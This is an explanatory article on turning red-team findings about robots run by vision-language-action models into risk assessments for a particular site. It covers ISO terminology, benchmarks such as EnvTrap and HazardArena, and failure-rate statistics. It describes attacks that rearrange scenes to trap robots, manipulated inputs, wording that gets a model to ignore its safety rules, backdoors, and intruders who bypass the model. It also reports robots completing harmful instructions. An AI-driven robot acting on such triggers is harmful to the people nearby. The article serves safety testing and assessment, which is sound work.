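# Assessing the risk at a particular site of weaknesses found when testing embodied AI

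## Vulnerability, hazard and risk

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a vehicle. Before deployment, testers look for conditions under which the system acts unsafely. A site risk assessment estimates how likely the weaknesses they found are to injure someone at a particular site, and how badly. The risk can differ between sites even when the robot and the test result are the same.

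Suppose a robot arm has one known weakness. When told to remove an object, it pulls the object out even if something else is resting on top. In a hall where workers pack goods in foam, the thing on top is usually another block of foam, which falls to the floor and has to be picked up. In a restaurant kitchen, it may be a pan of hot oil. Given the same kind of stack, the arm makes this mistake equally often in both places, but someone could be burned only in the kitchen.

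Most robots at work today are simpler than this one. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, mostly single-purpose units that do repetitive work such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. More versatile machines are arriving in warehouses and on city streets, and the paper cites a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, compared with some 2,500 in 2024. An assessor can list most of what might go wrong with a machine that repeats one task behind a fence, because its surroundings change little, but any such list will be incomplete for a robot that takes spoken orders among objects that people keep moving.

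Many of the newer systems run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. An image encoder turns the camera picture into numerical features, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into commands for the robot. Developers train the image and language parts on material from the web, then train the model on recorded demonstrations, some of them made by people steering a robot remotely. In this last stage the model learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements, and the training target has no term for their consequences. The model may learn careful habits from careful demonstrators, but mostly for scenes like those in the demonstrations.

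Pre-deployment testing runs the system, in simulation or on a real robot, through scenes chosen to make it fail. The tester sets up a triggering condition, which may be a scene, an instruction, a fault or an attack, and measures the conditional failure rate, which is the share of trials in which the system then acts unsafely. Car safety engineers already use the term "triggering conditions", which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes as the specific conditions of a driving scenario that set off a system reaction, which may end in a hazardous event. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested a weakness like the one above, using matched scenes for tasks such as clearing a desk. In one version, removing an object does no harm; in another, the object holds up something heavy; in a control version, the heavy thing stands beside it. The control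 looks as unusual as the dangerous layout, so a model that does harm only in the dangerous layout is not simply reacting to an unfamiliar picture.

### The terms

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from two safety engineering documents that predate robots controlled by language models. The International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) *Safety of machinery* (2010), or ISO 12100, is its basic standard for machine designers. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is guidance for people who draft safety standards. A revision of ISO 12100 is under way. According to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, two drafts failed and a third came out in August 2026, and the 2010 edition is still in place.

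A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the system act unsafely under some condition. Neither document defines the word, and specialists in machine security use it more narrowly. BSI's *Safety of machinery*, a text on the security of safety-related control systems, treats vulnerabilities as weaknesses that a security threat can exploit. That meaning is too narrow for a kitchen robot, because a cook who puts a pan down in the wrong spot creates the same condition as an intruder would.

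People most often confuse a vulnerability with a hazard, which both documents define as a potential source of harm. The pan of oil and the moving arm are hazards. The arm's failure to account for which objects rest on others is a vulnerability, because it can't hurt anyone by itself. The same confusion occurs with medical devices. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* traces some of it to the medical risk standard ISO 14971, whose examples of hazards include incorrect information on a display, although a wrong display injures nobody directly and is only one element in a chain of causes. The distinction matters in practice because a safety measure may address only one of the two. Retraining the model may fix the vulnerability, but the hot oil would still be there. Banning hot oil from the bench removes that hazard without fixing the model. IBF Solutions reports that the draft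 revision of ISO 12100 treats hacking in the same way, with a new note under which a cybersecurity breach adds no new hazard but can trigger hazardous events.

A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. Hot oil in an empty kitchen is a hazard, but the hazardous situation begins only when the cook walks in. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, such as the pan falling, though harm may not follow. A column in Outsourced Pharma (2021) says people commonly confuse the two by believing that a hazardous situation always leads to harm. For that reason, ISO 14971 separates the chance that the situation arises from the chance that it then hurts someone. ISO 12100 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, while Guide 51 also includes damage to property and the environment, so a crate of glasses that smashes without touching anybody is harm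 only under the Guide.

Exposure is how often people are where the hazard could hurt them. It is easy to confuse with how often the triggering condition occurs, especially because ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, uses "exposure" to mean how often a driving situation occurs. A robot on a night shift may encounter badly stacked trays every hour, but if it works in a locked room with nobody inside, exposure is zero.

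Avoidance is the chance that a person or a safeguard prevents the harm once the unsafe action has begun. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, but not every safeguard improves avoidance. A fence lowers exposure instead, by keeping people out of reach. An emergency stop can improve avoidance because somebody presses it after the arm has started to move, but it doesn't help if the oil falls before anyone can press it.

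Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. It is different from the failure rate, though readers of test reports can easily confuse the two. If a robot topples a foam block in nine trials out of ten, the failure is frequent but the harm is trivial. Severity also includes how many people could be exposed to the hazard, according to Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022).

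Both documents define risk, in the same words, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In everyday speech, people use "risk" and "hazard" as synonyms. ISO warns French readers against a similar confusion between "phénomène dangereux" (hazard) and "risque", which writers had sometimes used in its place. A robot's hazards go with it from site to site, but the risk depends on who is nearby and how often things go wrong there. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and ISO distinguishes between what remains after the designer's measures and what remains after the user has added protective measures too.

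### Three hard cases

Suppose testers found that a robot arm makes anything resting on its target fall in nearly every trial, and a packing firm wants to use it on a line where goods arrive singly on a belt, with nothing on top of them. The arm still has the vulnerability, but the vulnerability poses no risk on that line while goods keep arriving this way. The moving arm is still a hazard and still needs its fence, because ISO 12100 assumes that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures. That assumption does not extend to vulnerabilities, so the assessor may rule out the one route to injury that depends on objects resting on the target.

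The claim that the trigger never occurs at a site needs evidence from that site. It could occur by accident, for example when a belt jams and goods pile up, or when a fitter leaves a toolbox on a carton. ISO requires designers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that follows from readily predictable behaviour. However, a technical report on machine safety and IT security (ISO, 2018) places intentional abuse outside the scope of ISO 12100. This would exclude the adversary imagined by Liu and colleagues, who only rearranges objects already in the room. An assessor who kept strictly to the machinery standard could therefore declare the trigger absent without asking who might want to cause it.

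A robot beside a frail patient poses a risk even if testers have found no weakness in it. Its arm moves within reach of a patient who cannot step back, and a knock that would bruise a warehouse worker might break the patient's hip. ISO observes that even a start-up in the normal automatic cycle can be unexpected to the operator, and a drowsy patient will expect it less. In Guide 51, a "vulnerable consumer" is someone at greater risk because of age or physical or mental condition, among other reasons. "Vulnerable" here describes the person, whether or not the robot has a weakness.

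A finding of "no known weakness" also depends as much on the tests as on the robot. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. These figures are illustrative rather than measured on a real robot, but a short series of trials could easily miss faults much rarer than one in a hundred. Guide 51 cautions against using the word "safe" without qualification for a related reason. The public takes it to mean protection from all hazards, when it can only mean protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm.

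The robot that clears the desk poses a different problem. It did what it was told, so the machinery vocabulary fits it badly. ISO 12100 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and excludes items that consist of software only. Car engineers ran into this problem with vehicles that rely on sensors to understand their surroundings. In ISO 21448, ISO (2022) accepts that the intended function of such a system can cause hazardous behaviour even when the system is free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. An action can therefore carry out the instruction correctly and still be unsafe in the layout where the robot performs it.

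We can fairly say the weakness lies in the robot, and not in the untidy desk, if someone could have seen the danger from where the robot stood. Liu and colleagues kept the target object visible in both the harmless and the dangerous layout, and people who looked at a sample of the scenes could tell which were dangerous. The information was therefore available, and the model did not use it. If a screen had hidden the heavy object, the case for calling this a vulnerability of the model would be much weaker, but the risk to a person sitting under the edge of the desk would be just as great.

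### From trigger to injury

The hard cases differ in which links of one chain of events are present. First, a triggering condition arises when a cook sets a pan of oil on the tray that the robot must fetch. The robot acts unsafely by pulling the tray. Someone is standing close enough for the oil to reach her. She cannot escape because the pan falls before she can step back and no safeguard catches it. The oil burns her. If any of these links is missing, this injury does not happen.

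In the ISO/IEC scheme, the probability of harm depends on exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. This covers the chain of events leading to harm, but it combines two steps, the condition arising and the system responding badly to it, into a single hazardous event. Separating these steps is important for a robot controlled by an AI model because laboratory testers create the condition on purpose. Their trials can measure the robot's response but not how often the condition occurs in a given kitchen.

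| Link | What a laboratory can measure | What only the site can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Which conditions bring out the weakness | How often they occur there, by accident or by intent |
| Unsafe action | The conditional failure rate | How closely local objects, lighting and instructions resemble the test |
| Person in reach | How far the arm, or a load it drops, can travel | Who stands there, and for how much of the day |
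| No escape | The speed of the movement and the time the arm needs to stop | Whether people notice and can move away, and whether the safeguards work as installed |
| Injury | The force of a blow, or the weight and heat of a test load | What the robot handles there, and how frail the people are |

### Who supplies which part

In a May 2026 post on the blog of Failure-First, a research project he leads, Adrian Wedd proposed a similar division of the work. He asked regulators to require a risk assessment for each deployment, in which the developer (the firm that makes the system) identifies its "vulnerability profile" and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) maps the profile to its own workplace. He also drew the contrast between foam packaging and a kitchen. He would add compulsory testing before robots work near people, with testers reporting what they could not test, and monitoring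 afterwards, because developers update their models and workplaces change.

The evidence behind the post is thin. The post appears on the project's own blog, where Wedd writes that the research relies on scenario tests with modest sample sizes, not on documented incidents. Failure-First's home page lists 142,307 prompts across 258 models, which are only indirect evidence about robots at work in kitchens. The project also sells red-team assessments (paid attempts to make a system fail) and safety audits, and rules of this kind would create customers for them. The most striking figure in the post is that ordinary use may account for sixty times as much expected harm as deliberate attacks. In a separate assessment, Failure-First concedes that this ratio comes from a model, not from measurement, and that nobody has publicly documented an incident of this kind.

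This division of labour does not depend on those numbers, though. A developer cannot know where a customer's cooks put their pans, and few restaurants could run hundreds of trials on a robot. Machine safety already has a similar division, in which the designer is responsible for some protective measures and the user for others, such as supervision and training. Wedd's two roles leave out the integrator, the firm that fits the system into a workplace. The integrator may choose the gripper, set the speed and place the fence, and so settle several links in the chain before the deployer takes over. According to IBF Solutions, the possible "designers" under the August 2026 draft of ISO 12100 explicitly include manufacturers, integrators, suppliers and users.

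The deployer can also map only the conditions that the developer describes. A kitchen manager who is told that a robot "pulls out trays that have something standing on them" can look for such trays, whereas "unsafe in cluttered scenes" would leave her guessing which of her shelves count as cluttered.

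## What a laboratory finding establishes

A kitchen manager who knows that a robot pulls out trays with something standing on them will next want to know how often. A test can measure this only under its own conditions. In a physical experiment by Liu and colleagues, a robot running OpenVLA, a VLA that anyone can download, caused a hazard in 16 of 20 trials when the object it had to move was holding up another. The experiment establishes that rate only for that version of the model, on that robot, in that kind of layout.

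The conditional failure rate estimates P(unsafe action | trigger, system, set-up), the probability of an unsafe action given the trigger, system and set-up. It does not include P(trigger), the probability that the trigger occurs.

The laboratory set-up can affect results in unexpected ways. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots, cites the case of a policy (the trained model that chooses a robot's movements) that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After an unrelated change to the laboratory, the same policy succeeded in none of 8 trials from identical starting positions. If a success rate can change this much within one laboratory, it may not hold in a kitchen.

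### Three rates and their denominators

Liu and colleagues report three rates that are easy to mix up. The trap trigger rate is a conditional failure rate, the share of dangerous scenes in which the robot's action had a hazardous outcome. The safe-scene success rate is the share of safe scenes in which the robot completed the task without causing a hazard. The attack success rate is the share of scene pairs, each with one safe and one dangerous scene, in which the robot completed the task harmlessly in the safe scene and then caused a hazard in the dangerous one.

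For OpenVLA in simulation, the trap trigger rate was 80.0%, safe-scene success was 81.4% and the attack success rate was 62.9%. The attack success rate is lower mainly because it counts only cases where the robot also succeeds in the safe scene. The three rates come from separate runs, so they need not fit together exactly. The attack success rate is the right measure of whether moving the objects made the difference. A site assessor should start from the trap trigger rate, because the robot can burn a cook whether or not it would have succeeded in the safe scene.

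The success rate in safe scenes still helps in interpreting a low trigger rate, because a robot that can hardly pick anything up will rarely knock anything over.

### Scenes built to be dangerous

The EnvTrap benchmark has 143 templates in seven task families. The families involve pulling out an object that supports another, opening a microwave door into something nearby, carrying a cup too fast, gripping a bottle too shallowly, putting plastic into a hot pan, putting unsuitable material into a running microwave, and reaching through clutter. Some of these are clearer examples of a dangerous layout than others. For example, whether a bottle slips out of a shallow grip depends at least as much on how the robot grasps it as on where the bottle stands.

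Each template produces a safe scene, a dangerous scene and a harmless rearrangement, all with the same instruction. The scenes contain the same objects, but those other than the target may move by up to half a metre. Liu and colleagues screened every set of three. They first ran the simulation for 30 seconds without the robot to check that nothing fell over by itself. Next they executed the expected action, which had to cause a hazard in the dangerous scene and complete the task harmlessly in the other two. Finally, five volunteers had to agree unanimously that the layouts looked plausible.

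The team tested five action policies. Four are VLAs, and the fifth, ACT, is an imitation-learning model that they included for comparison.

| Policy (simulation) | Safe scenes completed without a hazard | Hazard in dangerous scenes | Hazard in harmless rearrangements | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4% | 62.9% |
| π0 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| RT-2 | 84.3% | 81.4% | 0.7% | 67.1% |
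| ACT | 85.7% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 78.6% |
| RDT | 88.6% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 74.3% |

The rate of hazardous outcomes averaged 83.4% in the dangerous scenes and stayed between 0 and 1.4% in the harmless rearrangements, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failures. Two other systems, which predict how a scene will change after an action, did no better, at 81.4% and 86.4%. Ten volunteers who each judged 30 scenes recognised 96.0% of the dangerous ones.

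For most of the policies, the rate of harm in dangerous scenes is close to the rate of success in safe ones. This is because the screening ensured that the expected action always causes a hazard in a dangerous scene, so a policy that ignores the layout will do harm about as often as it can do the task. π0, the most capable policy in the table, also did harm most often, at 92.9%. It is better than OpenVLA at carrying out the movement, so its higher rate of harm is not evidence that it understands layouts less well.

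In the main physical test, Liu and colleagues ran OpenVLA and π0 on real robots in three task families, with 60 trials per model in each type of scene. A larger physical test added RDT and covered all seven families. In that test, the robots caused a hazard in 346 of 420 trials in dangerous scenes (82.4%) and in 5 of 420 harmless rearrangements (1.2%). They completed the task in only 59.0% of trials in safe scenes. Harm in dangerous scenes was thus much more common than success in safe ones, probably because a clumsy pull can bring down a stack without completing the task.

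None of these numbers measures how often dangerous layouts occur. Liu and colleagues kept a dangerous scene only if the expected action did harm in it, and they chose how many such scenes to build. With equal numbers of dangerous scenes and harmless rearrangements, about 42% of all simulated trials would end in a hazard. With nine harmless rearrangements for every dangerous scene, the same policies would cause a hazard in about 9%. Neither figure describes a real kitchen, because the tester sets the ratio of dangerous to harmless scenes. The volunteers' approval doesn't show how often a layout occurs either, because they judged only that it could arise in such a room.

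### Checking the numbers

Each policy faced 140 trials in dangerous scenes, not 143 (one per template). No whole number out of 143 gives 80.0% or any of the other four rates, but all five fit a total of 140. A breakdown in an appendix confirms this total, with 20 trials in each of the seven task families. Neither the percentages nor the breakdown shows how many of the 143 templates those trials used.

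The same appendix reports a gap of 53 to 77 percentage points between the rates of harm in dangerous and safe scenes, which is harder to reconcile. A gap of 53 would mean that some model did harm in at least a quarter of its safe scenes, but every model completed at least 80% of its safe scenes without a hazard. Either one figure is wrong or they come from different experiments.

The system that Liu and colleagues call RT-2 may not be Google DeepMind's model of that name. They write that the VLAs in their main evaluation ran from released checkpoints, which are files of a model's trained weights. But according to a teaching page from VIPS, Google DeepMind has not released RT-2's weights, and Robotics Center's *RT-X vs OpenVLA* describes the related RT-2-X as proprietary and unavailable to outsiders. Neither page is a first-hand source, and the team may have had private access or used someone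 else's reconstruction under the same name. The team also trained "RT-2" further for a later experiment, which would normally require the weights. The doubt hardly affects the main result, because the other four policies average about 84%. But an assessor should not apply the RT-2 row to a product, because nobody can say which system it describes.

In the checklist at the end of their paper, Liu and colleagues concede that the main results have no error bars. A reader can work them out with the Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind a count. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, sets out the formula. For k unsafe outcomes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two limits are

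(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

OpenVLA's 112 hazards in 140 simulated trials are consistent with a hazard rate of about 73% to 86%. The 16 hazards in 20 physical trials give a range of 58% to 92%, which is too wide to rank one robot above another. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a rule of thumb for rates near one half: the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way with 10 trials and 10 points with 100. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a tester needs roughly 356 trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

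The formula matters most when a test finds no harm. If a robot does no harm in 10 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 28%. After 140 trials without harm, the upper limit is 2.7%. That may be acceptable if the robot could drop a piece of foam, but hardly if it could spill hot oil and meets the triggering condition several times a day.

These ranges assume that the trials are independent, and robot trials often are not. *Physical AI* notes that they may share a set-up or an operator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, adds that a claim about objects the robot has never seen depends on how many objects were tested, not on how often the robot handled each one. The larger physical test by Liu and colleagues had 420 trials per type of scene, but only one task in each of the seven families. The formula gives a range of 78% to 86% for its result, which is reasonable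 for more trials of those seven tasks but much too narrow for other tasks a customer may have in mind.

### When the request is the danger

In EnvTrap the instruction stays the same and the layout becomes dangerous. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the instruction, pairing safe and unsafe requests that call for nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. If a robot can do the safe version, its failure to do the unsafe one may mean that it recognised the danger; otherwise, the failure means very little.

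Chen and colleagues designed 51 scenarios and used ten of them for their main tests. They trained four VLAs on safe demonstrations only. By the end of training, π0 completed an average of 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones. As it got better at the safe tasks, it also got better at the unsafe ones. Early in training, π0 always failed to put a dangerous item, such as medication or a battery, into a drinking glass, but by the end it succeeded in 34% of trials.

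Completion is a strict measure, because a robot can carry out most of a dangerous procedure and then drop the object. The team therefore recorded three stages. An "attempt" begins when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, a "commit" occurs when the robot or the object reaches a position from which harm is imminent, and "success" on an unsafe task means that the robot has completed the harmful act. π0 reached the commit stage in 61% of unsafe trials, almost twice as often as it completed the harmful act. The commit rate may be the better guide for a site assessment, because a robot that drops a bottle of flammable liquid just above a hot surface endangers the cook about as much as one that pours it.

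Chen and colleagues also exclude episodes that fail to start or run out of time. Excluding a simulator crash is sensible, but a robot that stalls in front of a power socket until time runs out has not completed the harmful act. Dropping that trial from the denominator raises the unsafe completion rate.

On a real robot arm, π0 completed 46.0% of safe and 39.6% of unsafe instructions across five groups of tasks, with 100 trials per instruction. The completion rate for unsafe instructions ranged from 17% for mixing cleaning products to 82% for handing a dangerous object to a baby. The researchers used a soft mannequin for the baby, a power strip disconnected from the mains and an unlit cigarette, so the trials show what the robot did but not how badly anyone would have been hurt. The 39.6% average is also a poor measure of danger, because it gives equal weight to handing a baby a dangerous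 object and throwing valuables in the bin.

Using the same arm and base model, the team added training examples of the robot approaching a dangerous task and then withdrawing. Unsafe completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while performance on the safe tasks barely changed. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and unsafe requests looked alike, so the low rate may not carry over to new unsafe requests that closely resemble safe ones.

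### Time spent near a hazard

A robot may finish its task without an accident but spend much of the time close to one. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this across 66 simulated scenarios. At each time step they calculated safety margins, such as the distance between the arm and a hot surface minus the smallest distance they considered safe. A small margin puts the robot in a warning zone, and a negative one counts as a violation. "Risk exposure time" is the number of time steps in which at least one margin is in the warning zone or negative.

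In one episode, the robot lifted a pot as instructed but spent 62% of the time inside such zones. It was too near a spatial boundary for about 60% of the episode and too near a source of heat for about 40%, though the boundary was the only limit it crossed. Lyu and colleagues chose this episode as an illustration, so the 62% is not an average. A count of accidents would miss how long the robot spent this close to its limits, where it has little margin for error if a pan is slightly out of place.

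Risk exposure time measures how long the robot is near a hazard, whether or not anyone is in the room, so an assessor cannot enter it as people's exposure.

To compare models, Lyu and colleagues sort episodes by whether the robot completed the task and whether it broke a safety limit. The best of the four models in their main table, a variant of OpenVLA, succeeded safely in 42% of episodes, succeeded unsafely in 6%, failed safely in 37% and failed unsafely in 15%. Checking only successful episodes for violations would have found those in the 6% and missed those in the 15%. ACT, the weakest model, broke a safety limit in 49% of episodes.

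More capable models were safer in ForesightSafety-VLA but did more harm in HazardArena. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Most ForesightSafety-VLA scenarios involve a harmless task near a hazard, so a steadier, more precise robot avoids the hazard. The tasks in HazardArena's unsafe instructions are themselves harmful, and a more capable robot is better at carrying them out. A customer who upgrades the model could see some failure rates fall and others rise, and would need both kinds of test to find out. Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from simulated tabletop tasks with no people present.

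### Four kinds of finding

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, reviewed more than 500 papers and grouped attacks by the part of the system they affect, such as perception or planning. This grouping suits a developer who has to repair the system. For a site assessment, grouping findings by what causes the unsafe action is more useful, because the cause determines what the assessor has to look for.

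| Kind of finding | What brings it about | What the test can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe obedience | An ordinary instruction that does harm in this scene | The failure rate for that scene or request |
| Perception failure | Something that the sensors or the model misread, such as a reflection | The failure rate with that feature present |
| Manipulated input | A person who prepares a misleading instruction, image or signal | The failure rate once the manipulation has reached the robot |
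| Software flaw that gives control | An intruder who gains access to the robot's software | What the intruder could make the robot do |

Most of the findings described so far are cases of unsafe obedience. Liu and colleagues present theirs as an attack, but the robot receives an honest instruction and an accurate picture. Whether someone arranged the scene deliberately affects how often the scene occurs, but not how often the robot fails when it does. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cannot show whether a policy fails to predict the consequences, misreads the scene or executes the movement badly. An assessor can classify the finding without knowing which of these is the cause, but whoever repairs the model will need to find out.

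*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) examines a perception problem by comparing how well robot policies do the same tasks with and without a mirror in the scene. The main evaluation covers eight tasks, with 15 trials for each combination of policy, task and scene. Its main measure is the drop in task success, which is not a rate of harm because a robot that stops in front of its reflection and one that strikes the glass both count as failures. The researchers also recorded contact between robot and mirror, and someone assessing a glazed shop or a hospital bathroom would need those records more than the success rates. In ForesightSafety-VLA, changes to the camera image and the physical layout reduced safety more than ordinary rewording of instructions did.

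The failure rate for manipulated input applies only once an attacker has put the misleading material in front of the robot, such as a printed pattern that makes a camera system misread an object, or wording that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Li, Zheng and colleagues also describe backdoors, where someone tampers with a model during training so that it misbehaves on a hidden signal. A rate of 90% would mean that the manipulation usually works once it is in place, but not that anyone at the site could or would put it there.

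If a software flaw gives an intruder control, the AI model's behaviour may not matter. An intruder who can send commands straight to the motors bypasses the model, so good results on tests of its judgement would not help. If the flaw works every time, testers learn little by repeating the test. They learn more by finding out how far the control extends, for example whether the intruder could only watch through the camera, could move the arm, or could also raise its speed limit and disable the emergency stop.

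### What a usable test report states

The report should describe the trigger in terms that someone at the site can recognise. It should also give the limits of what the testers tried, such as the weight of the object on top, and state whether they changed the scene, the instruction or both.

It also has to identify the exact version of the system, including any further training. In HazardArena, a rate fell from 39.6% to 0.4% when only the training changed, so a buyer could not know from the name "π0" alone which figure applied.

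For the same reason, the report should name the arm, the gripper and the cameras, and give the speed at which the robot moved. Liu and colleagues found that RDT caused a hazard in 14 of 20 simulated trials of the task family that includes opening a microwave door, and in all 20 physical trials. OpenVLA's count fell from 14 in simulation to 10 on a real robot.

Testers should report trials as counts and explain every exclusion. In 5 of the 200 simulated scenes in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. The researchers removed those scenes and reported results out of 195. If they had kept them, a robot that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. In a safety test, a similar error could lead testers to record harm the robot did not cause or miss harm it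 did cause.

The assessor also needs to know who or what decided that an outcome was harmful. In EnvTrap's simulated scenes, software counted falling objects, spills and collisions, and in HazardArena's real-robot tests, an experimenter classified videos. EnvTrap's method could count a falling sponge as a hazard, although nobody would call it one in a packing hall. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues for robot tests generally, in which testers write down the criteria before the first run and someone who did not write them scores the results. If the test report lists what fell and where, the assessor can judge harm by the site's own standards.

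Each result needs a list of the safeguards that were active during the test. Liu and colleagues give separate rates with and without a monitor that blocks actions it predicts to be hazardous. An assessor who takes the lower rate, measured with the monitor on, and then reduces it further to account for the monitor has counted the monitor's effect twice. The same mistake can be made with speed limits, force limits and a supervisor ready to press the emergency stop.

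Finally, the testers should state what they left out. Chen and colleagues ran ten of their 51 scenarios in the main tests. Liu and colleagues chose physical tasks whose hazards they could measure and safely reset, which is reasonable but excludes hazards such as burning oil. The report may therefore have no figure for the hazard that most worries the kitchen manager, and she needs to be able to see that it was never tested.

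## From test conditions to conditions at a site

The laboratory's failure rate for loaded trays gives the kitchen manager a rough estimate of how often the robot will fail when it encounters one. She still needs to find out how often it will encounter them in her kitchen, and whether the laboratory's rate holds there, with her lighting, her trays and her cooks giving the instructions. These questions need different evidence, because counting trays won't reveal that a camera mounted lower than in the laboratory has changed the robot's behaviour.

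### The operational profile

Software engineers had to estimate how often faults would cause failures long before robots ran on language models. A fault in a telephone exchange may appear only when a caller combines two rarely used services, so the number of failures depends on the callers as well as on the program. John Musa, a software reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a way to account for this in the magazine IEEE Software in 1993. His operational profile lists the operations users perform and the probability of each. Testers can then concentrate on the most used operations and estimate how often the system will fail in service.

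For a robot, the profile lists the conditions it meets at a site, with the share of its tasks that fall under each. If the assessor also has a failure rate for every condition, the rate for the site is a weighted average:

site failure rate = Σ (share of site tasks in the condition × failure rate in the condition)

The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover everything the robot does, so that the shares add up to 100%. If dim light makes the robot more likely to pull out a loaded tray, "loaded tray in dim light" needs a line of its own, because neither the rate for loaded trays nor the rate for dim light applies to it.

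Suppose a robot acts unsafely in 1% of ordinary scenes and in 80% of trap scenes, where the layout makes a normal instruction dangerous. These round numbers are not far from the EnvTrap results. The table gives the expected failures in 1,000 tasks for three mixes of ordinary and trap scenes.

| Where the robot works | Share of trap scenes | Failures in ordinary scenes | Failures in trap scenes | Overall failure rate |
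|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, half and half | 50% | 5 | 400 | 40.5% |
| Packing hall | 0.1% | 10 | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| Kitchen | 10% | 9 | 80 | 8.9% |

In the packing hall, about 93% of the failures happen in ordinary scenes. The red team was looking for traps, so its report may not describe those failures. If the developer retrains the model until it handles traps as well as ordinary scenes, failures per 1,000 tasks drop from 89 to 10 in the kitchen, but only from 10.8 to 10 in the packing hall. Before retraining, traps and ordinary scenes cause equal numbers of failures when about one task in 81 is a trap.

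The assessor should carry forward each line of the profile, not only the total, because the failures can differ in severity. The packing hall's ten ordinary failures may all be dropped cartons, while the rare trap causes something heavy to fall.

The formula also helps in deciding what to measure next. Across the range of 73% to 86% for OpenVLA's rate in dangerous scenes, the overall rate in the packing hall varies by little more than 0.01 percentage points. But if traps make up 1% of tasks there instead of 0.1%, the overall rate rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. A few days of counting traps in the hall would therefore improve the estimate more than hundreds of further laboratory trials.

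To estimate the number of incidents, the assessor needs the number of tasks as well as the rate. A packing robot that does 2,000 tasks a day meets two traps a day if 0.1% of its tasks contain one, whereas a kitchen robot that fetches ten trays a day meets only one a day if 10% of its tasks do.

### Gathering a profile

An assessor can start with a log of tasks, either from the robot or from the people who do the job now. A log gives the number and kind of tasks but often omits the detail that matters. An entry such as "fetch tray 4" does not record that a pan was standing on the tray. Someone therefore has to watch the work, in person or on video, and check it against a description of the trigger. These observations have to cover the night shift and the busiest hours as well as quiet periods.

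Near-miss reports add cases that an observer would rarely see, such as a pan that a cook caught as it slid. They are poor evidence of how often such cases occur, because people report some and forget others, and nobody records how often nothing went wrong. Interviews have the same weakness, but a night porter or a maintenance fitter may mention a condition that the assessor had not thought of, and the assessor can then count how often it occurs.

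Ando, who works at Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* for systematic logging of failures, near misses, human interventions and calibration drift. Ando wants time-stamped records from the machine wherever possible, because people label events inconsistently afterwards. The paper is a perspective piece with no data of its own, but it describes a problem that anyone compiling a profile could run into. A robot may have few collisions only because an engineer keeps restarting it and an operator rewrites its instructions after misunderstandings. Similarly, if cooks learn to clear a tray before they call the robot, the log will contain hardly any loaded trays until a new cook starts who doesn't know to do this.

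Even a careful observer can easily miss rare conditions. If loaded trays turn up in one task in a thousand, the chance of seeing none in 500 tasks is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The observer would have to watch about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If she sees none in 500, she should not enter zero in the profile, because that count is compatible with a share of up to about 0.6%. At that share, the packing hall's overall failure rate would be about 1.5%.

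This calculation assumes that loaded trays turn up independently of each other, which may not be true. A jammed belt can produce thirty piled-up cartons in ten minutes and then none for a month. An observer who visits only in March will also miss whatever the staff do differently at Christmas.

A profile made before the robot arrives is also limited because it describes how people do the job. Staff may stack things differently once a machine does the fetching, and a robot that drops objects creates clutter for its next task. The assessor can use the early profile to decide whether to run a trial, but should count again once the robot is working.

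### Changes that alter the failure rate

Even an accurate profile gives a wrong answer if its failure rates were measured in conditions unlike those at the site. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of a standard set of simulated robot tasks, including the layout of objects, the lighting, the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Under modest changes, success rates fell from 95% to below 30%. Camera viewpoint and starting position were among the features that affected the models most, and an integrator is likely to change both when installing a robot in a new room.

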